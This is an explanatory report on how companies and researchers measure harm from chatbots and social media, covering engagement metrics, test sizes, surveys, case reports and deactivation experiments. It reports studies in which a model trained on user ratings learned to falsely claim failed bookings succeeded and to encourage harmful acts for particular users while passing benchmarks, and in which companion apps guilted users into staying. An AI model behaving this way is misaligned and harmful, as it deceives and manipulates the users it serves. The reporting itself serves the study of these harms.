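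A target for daily use can also put pressure on a company that has just made its product safer. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This was consistent with the August statement, which had kept daily return as a measure.

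### What companies track in 2026

OpenAI has since changed its top-level metric. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a December memo from Greg Brockman, the company's president. Brockman told staff to aim for "time-discounted revenue", which presumably means money counts for more the sooner it arrives. He called weekly users a proxy metric that needs "a second step to turn into revenue", and asked staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years.

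How a chatbot company earns money could affect users for better or worse. A flat subscription fee gives the company no direct reason to prefer that a subscriber use the product for six hours a day rather than ten minutes a week. But OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast, and advertising usually earns more when people use a product more. A bigger worry is discounting, because the best commercial argument for avoiding harm is that harmed users eventually leave, and a company that plans six months ahead and discounts later income will give that loss less weight.

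OpenAI still intends to increase its 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Constantin's article. It missed its target of one billion by the end of 2025, and subscriber defections remained a challenge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents more frequent use and a wider range of tasks as signs that adoption is deepening. A wider range of tasks could mean that people have found more uses for a good tool, but it could also be a sign of growing dependence.

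Companion apps have been more open about trying to increase use. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai's researchers compared models by retention and by average time spent per visiting user, a proxy for engagement. They divided the share of a group active around a given time by the same share in the control group. For a summary score, they assumed that engagement follows the curve αt^γ, where t is time, α sets the starting level and γ sets how quickly interest fades. A model could therefore score higher by engaging people more at first or by keeping their interest for longer, whether or not they benefited from the time.

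Published research from other companies shows some of what they collect. Meta has trained a chatbot on heart emojis, and Anthropic collects thumbs ratings on Claude, but collecting ratings doesn't mean a company uses them to choose releases. Regulators have begun to ask for internal records. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena covering sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

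### Training on thumbs alone

In the April update, user ratings were one of several reward signals. Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then used the updated model in the next round. The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-style talk, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and politics.

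Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed in a way the user could not see. Simulated users tended to mark down replies that mentioned an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage theft, violence or drug use when users wanted encouragement.

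OpenAI's main remedy in 2025 was to add sycophancy tests, but the same experiment suggests that such tests can miss harmful behavior. The researchers ran their harmful models through public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2 percent of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model's scores matched those of the original. The model gave harmful replies only in response to particular cues about a user, which a general benchmark is unlikely to contain.

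Neither attempted fix solved the problem. Mixing in safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. The researchers recommend looking closely at the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on, which usually only the developer can do.

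The conversations were simulated and lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers call the set-up for risky choices unrealistic. A commercial model also has other reward signals that counteract the ratings. Even so, the experiment gives a company good reason not to treat a clean benchmark score as proof that training on approval was harmless.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Usage data rarely show what a person wanted, except when the person says goodbye. Someone who types "I'm heading off now" has said they want to leave, and anything that keeps them typing works against that wish. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues used goodbyes to study companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

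Users said goodbye in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and the rate passed 50 percent among the most engaged users. A tactic aimed at goodbyes will therefore reach the heaviest users most often.

The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to delay the exit. PolyBuzz did so in 59 percent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5, Chai in 13.5 and Flourish in none. The paper's headline average of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31 percent. The paper's summary also refers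 to "real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's side of the conversation. The audit also can't establish that the companies wanted these replies. On Character.ai, for instance, users create the characters, and some may have written clingy ones.

An experiment with 1,161 American adults then tested whether the tactics work. Each person chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. The neutral reply was plainer in this version.

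| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic increased use, and enjoyment did not explain any of the increases. The "one more thing" tactic had the largest effect. Curiosity drove the response to it, but part of the effect is mechanical, since people have to reply to hear more. Anger contributed to the extra messages in all five groups. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

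The figures for quitting weaken the idea that tracking retention will protect users. The pleading and arm-grabbing replies put people off, so a company that watched retention might well remove them. But the reply that prolonged conversations most did not make people significantly more likely to say they would quit, so the company would miss it. However, people stated these intentions after reading a single exchange, and months of such replies might annoy them more.

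A company could measure the share of conversations containing a farewell in which the user is still typing a few minutes later. This metric would miss everyone who closes the app without saying goodbye, and it would count some people who stayed because they remembered another question. But it needs only ordinary logs, and if it rose after an update, the company would know to read the chatbot's replies.

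### How many users a test needs

Even a company that counts a harm may run too small a test to see it change. For a measure that is either true or false of each user, the standard formula for the number of users needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of users with the outcome on the old version, and p₂ is the share on the new one. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

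If approval rises from 80 to 81 percent, the squared term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1539, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each group needs about 24,600 users. A harm may affect far fewer users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If an update raises this share by a fifth, to 0.18 percent, the bracket falls to about 0.0033, but the squared difference falls much further, to 0.00000009. Each group then needs about 287,000 users, nearly twelve times as many.

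A test designed around approval would probably miss this harm. With 24,600 users in each group, the company would expect about 37 cases on the old version and 44 on the new one, and have roughly a one in eight chance of a statistically significant result. Yet a rise of 0.03 percentage points would affect 240,000 more people across the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025.

OpenAI has enough users for the larger test, since two groups of 287,000 make up about one in 2,000 of its current weekly users. In the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a data scientist guesses that most changes in OpenAI's metrics are statistically significant at its scale, and argues that the company could probably measure effects on vulnerable groups precisely too. That is plausible for harms the company counts, but in spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations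 for signs of self-harm or distress, so a test of any size would have missed a change in them.

Smaller companies have a harder time detecting rare harms. With groups of 10,000 users, the size Chai used in its 2023 tests, a harm affecting 0.15 percent of users would have to rise to about 0.35 percent before the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting it. These companies can run tests for longer or pool results from several similar updates, but they will still miss some increases.

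Labelling errors further increase the number of users a test needs. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of affected users but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. Most of its flags will be false alarms, and detecting the same rise from 0.15 to 0.18 percent will take about 1.7 million users per group.

An A/B test needs fewer users if it focuses on conversations where harm is more common. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8 percent of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software, which made up about 40 percent of use. With one conversation per user, a test needs about 4,900 users in each group to detect a 20 percent relative rise from 8 percent, but about 42,600 to detect the same relative rise from 1 percent. The company should choose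 these users by what they talked about before the test began. If it compares all relationship conversations that take place during the test, a new version that draws more people into light chat about their love lives could lower the rate of harm without helping anyone.

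## What users report: surveys, complaints and case reports

An A/B test can detect a harm only if someone measures it, and the most direct way to do that is to ask users. In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked a large random sample of its users about bad experiences on the app. Their answers looked far worse than the figures its parent company, Facebook (now Meta), was publishing at the time.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

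Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned in 2019 as a consultant on the wellbeing of Instagram's users. Béjar (2023) explains in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that his team wanted to set goals for reducing bad experiences as users defined them, because many broke no company rule. Managers did not adopt the whole plan, but they gave the team more resources. The result was the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, known internally as BEEF.

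An internal slide deck from Meta (2024), which became a court exhibit, describes the survey. Staff listed 22 issues, and each person answered questions about five chosen at random. A typical question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, had happened longer ago, or had not happened. According to documents on an older company survey, without the middle option people tend to report last month's bad experience as last week's.

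Anyone who reported an issue from the past week then answered further questions about one such issue, including where and how often it happened, how they felt and whether Instagram had supported them. The researchers could also match answers to usage logs. Press accounts differ on the sample size. The Record gives about 238,000 users, while Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* gives 270,000 responses.

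In the past week, 51.6 percent of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. That figure is hard to interpret. It includes some mere annoyances, because the full list of 22 issues included seeing too many adverts and having the app crash. But it would have been higher if respondents had been asked about all 22.

The rates for single issues are more informative. Afriday News' *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that among users under 16, 26 percent had seen hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity, more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts, and 13 percent had received unwanted sexual advances. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) reports that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had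 seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, and Shepparton News reported that about 8 percent had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to.

Averages hid differences between girls and boys. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4 percent of girls and 14.6 percent of boys said they had felt worse about themselves, while 8.6 percent of girls and 14.4 percent of boys said someone had bullied them. Users over 45 had the lowest rates on 21 of the 22 issues.

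The first figures Béjar gave executives were higher: 24.4 percent of the youngest group had received unwanted advances. He explained in his notes that this was a share of the people who had reported at least one bad experience, not of everyone their age. About 54 percent of that age group had reported at least one, and 24.4 percent of 54 percent is about 13 percent, which matches the corrected figure. Using the wrong denominator had nearly doubled the rate. In testimony quoted by Rappler, Béjar called 13 percent "still a shocking number".

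Instagram also gave the survey to a holdout group that had not received the wellbeing teams' recent changes, and chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. People on the current version reported less exposure to disturbing violence and less trouble posting, but more worry about their data. A company can therefore use survey answers as an outcome in a controlled comparison, just as it uses clicks.

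### Why Meta's published figures were so much lower

Meta publishes the prevalence of content that breaks its rules, meaning the share of content views that show such content. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that staff estimate this share by labeling a sample of views, so a post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to how often it is seen. The company compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) argues that prevalence is the company's most important metric because it also captures what moderators missed.

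*Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) reports that bullying and harassment accounted for five to six of every 10,000 views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. That looks tiny beside the one in seven young boys who had said that someone bullied them within a week.

Much of the gap comes from dividing by views instead of people. At a rate of 5.5 in 10,000 views, someone who sees 200 posts and comments a day, or 1,400 a week, would see bullying about 0.8 times a week on average. If every user saw that many and the bullying were spread among them at random, 54 percent would see it at least once a week. But some people see much more bullying than others, so the share would be lower. In the survey, the share of users who had seen bullying in the past week ranged from 10.6 percent of those over 45 to 31.1 percent of those aged 22 to 26. A rate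 of 0.05 percent of views and a rate of 20 percent of users could therefore both be correct for the same app in the same week.

Counting views also gives little weight to the person a comment targets. If only the target reads a cruel comment, it counts as one of that person's 1,400 views, however much it hurts, while a mildly abusive post that goes viral adds millions of views.

The definitions differed too. Instagram's survey question about bullying covered insults, disrespect and exclusion. Meta's metric covered only rule-breaking posts that reviewers could recognise without hearing from the target. Davis and Bhattacharyya themselves point out that much bullying depends on context, since the same rude greeting can be a joke between friends and abuse from a stranger. When someone told Béjar's 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen", it upset her but broke no rule. Facebook's research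 from 2018 had found that users rated borderline posts as harmful as posts that broke the rules.

The metric, which samples viewed posts, would also miss harm in private chat. Of the people who had received unwanted advances, 68.6 percent said it happened there.

Surveys can also err in the other direction. People misremember dates and disagree about what counts as an insult. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, pointed out that the survey was worldwide and had not precisely defined an unwanted advance. Afriday News reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between such surveys and prevalence, and said that Meta acts on both. In The Hill's *Former Meta staffer’s allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill*, he credited surveys with leading to features such as warnings on hurtful comments. Instagram users who saw a warning edited or deleted the comment about half the time.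 But Mosseri, Instagram's head, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition.

Meta's defence is partly right. Prevalence is a reasonable measure of how well moderators enforce the rules, and moderators cannot use a survey to identify which post to remove. But the company published prevalence regularly and, according to Mosseri, did not generally share survey results. Béjar (2023) told the Senate that the published figures "grossly understated" how often users came to harm. Even if the figures were accurate, they would have badly misled anyone who read them as a measure of users' experience. Meta still publishes them, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.14 to 0.15 percent of Instagram views in the second quarter of 2026.

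Counting complaints would have been even less informative. In an October 2021 message to executives, Béjar estimated that users reported about 1 percent of their bad experiences and that the company removed the content in 2 percent of those reported cases. The number of complaints also changes with the size and position of the report button, so a firm that makes complaining easier will seem to have grown more harmful. Complaints are still worth reading because they contain details that nobody thought to ask about.

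### How the threshold changes the message

Facebook's research on problematic use shows how much a result can depend on how researchers define the problem. In 2019 Justin Cheng and two colleagues at Facebook published *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, based on a survey of 20,000 American users. They counted use as problematic only if the person reported both trouble controlling it and a serious effect on sleep, work or relationships. By that definition, 3.1 percent of users had a problem, a figure the researchers described as an upper bound.

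Internal surveys that became public two years later used a wider definition, and about one user in eight reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. A Wall Street Journal article, which a committee of the U.S. Congress (2024) later entered into a hearing record, converted this share into a figure of about 360 million people. Lawyers suing Meta have since said that the 2019 survey also found "mild" problems in another 55 percent of users, and that the company did not publish this finding.

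Depending on the definition, problematic use affects 3 percent, 12.5 percent or 58 percent of users. The threshold does not explain the whole difference, because the 3 and 58 percent figures cover Americans, while the 12.5 percent figure is global. A company can use the lowest figure to argue that a small minority of users need better tools, whereas 12.5 percent makes the product's design look like the problem. The 58 percent figure probably includes many people who merely wish they scrolled less.

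Facebook replied in 2021 that "problematic use" is not the same as addiction, and that researchers have also applied the term to televisions and smartphones. The objection to the word "addiction" is fair, but someone who loses sleep and neglects their children has a problem whatever it is called. A company can avoid much of this argument by choosing its thresholds before it sees the survey answers and publishing the results for all of them, so that readers can see how many people fall just below each threshold.

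### Scales for loneliness and dependence

Researchers who study chatbots have borrowed some questionnaires from psychology and written others.

Loneliness is the easiest of these to measure. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has been in use since the 1970s and asks, for example, how often people feel that they lack companionship. Its current version has 20 items, and researchers have tested it and its shorter forms in many populations. The scale measures how lonely someone is, but the answers can't show whether a chatbot contributed.

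Emotional dependence is harder to measure. OpenAI and MIT researchers used the Affective Dependence Scale, a set of nine items that psychologists wrote about relationships between people. Some of the items, such as those about craving contact, transfer well to a chatbot. But a chatbot is always available and requires nothing in return, so someone may depend on one heavily without the fear of abandonment that marks dependence on a partner. Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University designed a questionnaire specifically for people's attachment to AI. It distinguishes anxious attachment, in which people want constant reassurance from the AI, from discomfort with closeness to it.

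Sen-Chi Yu and colleagues published the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024. Its items cover symptoms like those of addiction, and the paper's title describes the work as "a preliminary report".

The published evidence for the newer scales mostly shows that the items are consistent with one another and that scores correlate with other questionnaires. Before using such a scale to decide on a release, a company would also need to know whether people with high scores sleep worse or see less of their friends six months later, and whether clinicians who interview them agree that something is wrong. Clinicians have no accepted diagnosis of chatbot dependence against which to check a cut-off, so any claim that "x percent of users are dependent" depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose.

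Scales modelled on addiction can also misclassify ordinary attachment as illness. In 2021 Liam Satchell and colleagues rewrote a standard social media addiction questionnaire to ask about spending time with friends in person. By the usual scoring, 69 percent of their 807 respondents counted as addicted to their friends. Thinking about something often and missing it when it is gone are poor signs of harm on their own. A dependence scale for chatbots needs items about what the person has lost, such as sleep, work or time with other people.

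These weaknesses matter less for tracking a product over time. A company that asks comparable samples of users the same questions before and after an update can learn something from a rise in the average score, even if it can't say what score counts as dependence.

### What population surveys have found

The larger surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly ask how people use chatbots, and much less about whether the use harms them.

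Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once. A third used one for social purposes, including romance and practising conversation. About a third of those who had used one said they had discussed something serious with it instead of a person. Pew Research Center, which asked a narrower question, reported in February 2026 that 12 percent of American teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that a third of adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, while 4 percent did so daily, so estimates of how common such use is depend on the frequency counted.

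Other surveys measure outcomes closer to harm. In a paper published in January 2026, Roy Perlis and colleagues analysed answers from 20,847 American adults. About 10 percent used generative AI every day, and these people had roughly 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression than people who did not use it. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether AI use worsens depression or depressed people use AI more.

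Ryan McBain and colleagues found in 2025 that 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 93 percent of those users found it helpful. Much of the advice may have been good, but the young man who talked to Noah would probably also have said that the chatbot helped him.

Question wording can also obscure how many people had an experience themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another non-profit organisation, reported in 2025 that 19 percent of American high school students said they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. If one student in a class of thirty had such a relationship and the rest knew about it, all thirty could answer yes. Facebook's older survey handled this better by asking separately whether people had seen a problem themselves and whether they had heard of it happening to others.

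None of these surveys shows how common emotional reliance is. General surveys are also unreliable for very rare harms. If one person in 1,000 has had a delusion that a chatbot reinforced, and one respondent in 100 ticks "yes" by mistake or for fun, a survey of 10,000 people will record about ten real cases and a hundred false ones. The reported rate will be about eleven times the true rate.

### What case reports add

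Survey designers can ask only about harms they already have in mind. In spring 2025, few people outside psychiatry had thought to ask users whether a chatbot had confirmed a delusion, so the first evidence came from individual cases.

Journalists found many of these cases. The New York Times investigation that reported on the version called HH also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Luciana Ramos, collects examples of very different harms from a search of news media and academic databases ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). One woman with severe mental illness came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking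 her medication. A man with no history of mental illness followed a chatbot's advice to have "minimal interactions" with friends and family. Some role-play characters on Character.AI coached young users on hiding fresh wounds. By its own description, the report is anecdotal, and it mixes real users with testers posing as patients.

Clinicians can add information that reporters usually lack, such as a diagnosis, medication records and months of follow-up. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describe users who drift over days or weeks towards delusion or a suicidal crisis. They also describe harm that develops through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people without any overtly unsafe reply, which a company would miss if it searched only for dangerous messages.

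Lawsuits can bring out records that only the user's family or the company holds. The Raine family's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. If that is right, OpenAI had a measurement and did not act on it. Seven more complaints followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Earlier complaints against Character.AI concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after an intense relationship with a chatbot, and an 11-year-old girl whom the service allegedly exposed to sexual content. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, and lawyers choose cases that they think they can win. Deaths of young people with long saved transcripts are therefore likely to be over-represented, and less visible harms, such as a year lost to excessive chatbot use, are likely to be missing.

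Details of a case can also change between reports. Frances and Ramos describe a 35-year-old man whom police shot after he came to believe that someone had "killed" his chatbot companion. Morrin and colleagues describe what appears to be the same man but give his age as 25. Someone counting cases from the literature could easily count him twice.

The larger problem is that case reports don't show how often harm occurs. Fifty crises among 800 million weekly users would be one in 16 million, but reporters found only the people who came forward or whose families did. Chatbots also don't cause every crisis that involves them. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated in a 2019 review of international studies that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 800 million people would have more than 200,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots were harmless, and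 many of those people would have been talking to ChatGPT at the time. A detailed case can make it plausible that a chatbot worsened one person's illness, but estimating how often that happens requires comparing users with similar people who do not use chatbots or who use them differently.

### Side-effect reporting for chatbots

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial with a few thousand patients will often miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a similar system. Doctors, patients and relatives can all report. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event, not proof that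 the drug was responsible.

Such reports cannot give a rate either. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a typical system missed about 94 percent of side effects. Regulators get around this by comparing reports with one another. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

For a chatbot, a is the number of reports about one model that mention a given problem, such as delusions, and b is the number of other reports about that model. c and d are the same counts for all other models. If 40 of 200 reports about one model mention delusions, against 50 of 1,000 reports about the others, the ratio is 20 percent divided by 5 percent, or 4. The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people use each model. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove harm, because a single prominent news story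 about a model can prompt dozens of similar reports.

Frances and Ramos propose drug regulation as a template for chatbots, including public reporting of adverse effects. A useful chatbot report would record:

- the model, its version and the date, with settings such as memory or a chosen persona
- how long the person used it each day, and at what hours
- what happened, how serious it was, and when it began relative to the chatbot use
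- earlier diagnoses, medication, drug use and recent life events
- what happened when the person cut down or stopped, and if they later went back
- the relevant conversations, if the person consents
- who is reporting, and how they know

Reports are especially helpful when they include what happened after the person stopped using the chatbot. When a side effect fades after a patient stops taking a drug, doctors treat that as a clue that the drug caused it. The version and date matter more for chatbots than for drugs because a chatbot can change from one week to the next. The flattering version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn within days, and a cluster of reports from those days would have been very informative if anyone had been collecting them.

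Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to file brief reports of suspected cases, invite patients to donate transcripts, and link both to health records, including those of hospital admissions and self-harm. This would help researchers move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Danish psychiatrists, including Morrin's co-author Søren Dinesen Østergaard, have already searched the existing notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them. That count is a minimum, since it depends on a clinician having asked about chatbots and written down the answer. Clinical records will also miss the many people who never see a psychiatrist, and linking the records to private conversations requires strict safeguards.

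### The people whom surveys miss

A survey can misstate the rate of harm if harmed users are more or less likely to respond than other users. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's users come to harm, and 10 percent of them answer a survey, compared with 20 percent of other users. If 10,000 people receive the survey, 50 harmed users and 1,900 others will reply, and the company will report a harm rate of 2.6 percent, about half the true rate. A survey can also overstate harm if people with a grievance are more likely to answer. In Instagram's survey, only 67.5 percent of respondents reached the final question, which asked their age, so the rates by age describe only the people who finished.

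A company can use its logs to correct for some of this. If the people who ignore the survey use the chatbot more at night, the company can give extra weight to the night-time users who did reply. It can't correct for differences that the logs don't show, and it can't count users it doesn't acknowledge having. The youngest age group in Instagram's survey was 13 to 15, yet Béjar testified in August 2026 that he had found tens of thousands of younger children on the app. He also testified that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of suspected under-13s (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Meta rejects the states' claims in that case.

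Memory is a smaller problem if the questions are concrete and cover a short period. People can say whether they slept badly last night more reliably than they can estimate how much a chatbot has affected their sleep since spring. But short periods are better for measuring insults and unwanted messages than for measuring emotional reliance, which may take months to develop. To track slower changes, a company could ask a random sample of new users about their sleep, their work and the people they have spoken to, and repeat the same questions one, three and six months later. It could then compare each person's answers over time without asking them to remember how they used to be.

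Former users need a separate survey because, as Instagram's teenagers showed, people whose use interferes with their lives are more likely to delete an app. A survey of current users will therefore miss many of the most important respondents. A chatbot company could ask new users for permission to contact them after they stop, then survey a random sample of those inactive for two months. Many will not reply, and some will just have switched to a competitor. An outside pollster can reach former users through a general population sample, which doesn't depend on the company's contact list or on former users' goodwill towards the company.

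Users with delusions are the hardest to survey, because they may answer every question promptly and say that the chatbot has changed their life for the better. Asking them about satisfaction is useless. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking instead how certain people are of a belief before and after a conversation, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. If a user went from 60 to 95 percent certain that the neighbours are spying on them, the change would show up in these answers but not in a five-star rating. Measuring certainty works only while a belief is still forming, because someone who is already completely certain will show no change. The psychiatrists also warn that some of their highest-risk patients say the least.

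At that stage a relative is often the better witness. Parents and partners notice when someone stops sleeping, misses work or talks only about a chatbot, and families supplied many of the details in the press investigations and lawsuits. A chatbot company could offer relatives a reporting form, as drug regulators do, and have trained staff read the reports. It would also need to protect the user, because some relatives will report an adult out of dislike for the person's politics, religion or relationship with an AI, and an abusive partner could use the form to find out about someone's private conversations. The company can accept a report without confirming that the person has an account. It should also keep these reports separate from users' own answers, because people who live alone often have nobody to file one, and they may be among the most likely to rely on a chatbot.

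## Controlled experiments on wellbeing

Surveys can show that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, but not why. Chatbots may make people lonely, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else may cause both. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps only a little. Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk surveyed 2,000 adults four times over a year and linked even small increases in chatbot use to greater loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But someone whose marriage is breaking down may use a chatbot more in March and feel lonelier in June without one causing the other. The year-long study of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* has the same weakness, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

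Random assignment, which A/B tests already use, deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, both groups will contain about the same shares of lonely people and people in failing marriages, even if nobody measures either trait.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Almost everyone who wants social media already has it, so researchers usually pay users to stop. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections, through adverts that did not reveal the topic. The researchers asked each person how much they would want to be paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks. About 61 percent named less than $102, and a random part of this group was paid to deactivate their accounts. More than 90 percent of those paid stayed away, and fewer than 2 percent of the sample missed the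 final survey.

People who left Facebook gained an average of an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. Their wellbeing, measured by an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. That is 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. They also knew less about the news. About 80 percent agreed that the break had been good for them, but they wanted a substantial payment to stay away for another four weeks.

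Academics and Meta staff then ran a much larger experiment together before the 2020 presidential election, and Meta could not block publication. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of the users on each platform $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because the control group also left for a while, everyone knew they were in a study about quitting, which reduced differences in expectations and dropout between the treatment and control groups.

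At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break improved their reported emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The Instagram result missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance, after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Women aged 18 to 24 improved more from leaving Instagram, by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

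People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but cut their total time on phone apps by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so that experiment compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube and other apps. A chatbot experiment could also end up comparing one chatbot with its rivals. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited took part, so the results may not hold for everyone else.

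Both experiments also show how far correlations can mislead. The effects measured in the 2018 experiment were far smaller than the usual correlational methods would have suggested. In the 2020 data, those methods erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes got the sign wrong. A company therefore can't correct a correlation between use and loneliness with a standard discount.

### Project Mercury

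Meta had started its own research on quitting before the election experiment. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that the work, called Project Mercury, began in 2019 and was meant to explore how apps affected polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social interactions. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with Nielsen, a survey firm, to test the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The documents came to light in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies.

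Meta called off further work and did not publish the result. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the school districts allege Meta dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee objected that "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison" and added an unhappy face, according to Firstpost. Another compared keeping quiet to the conduct of the tobacco industry. Legal Reader reports that the districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

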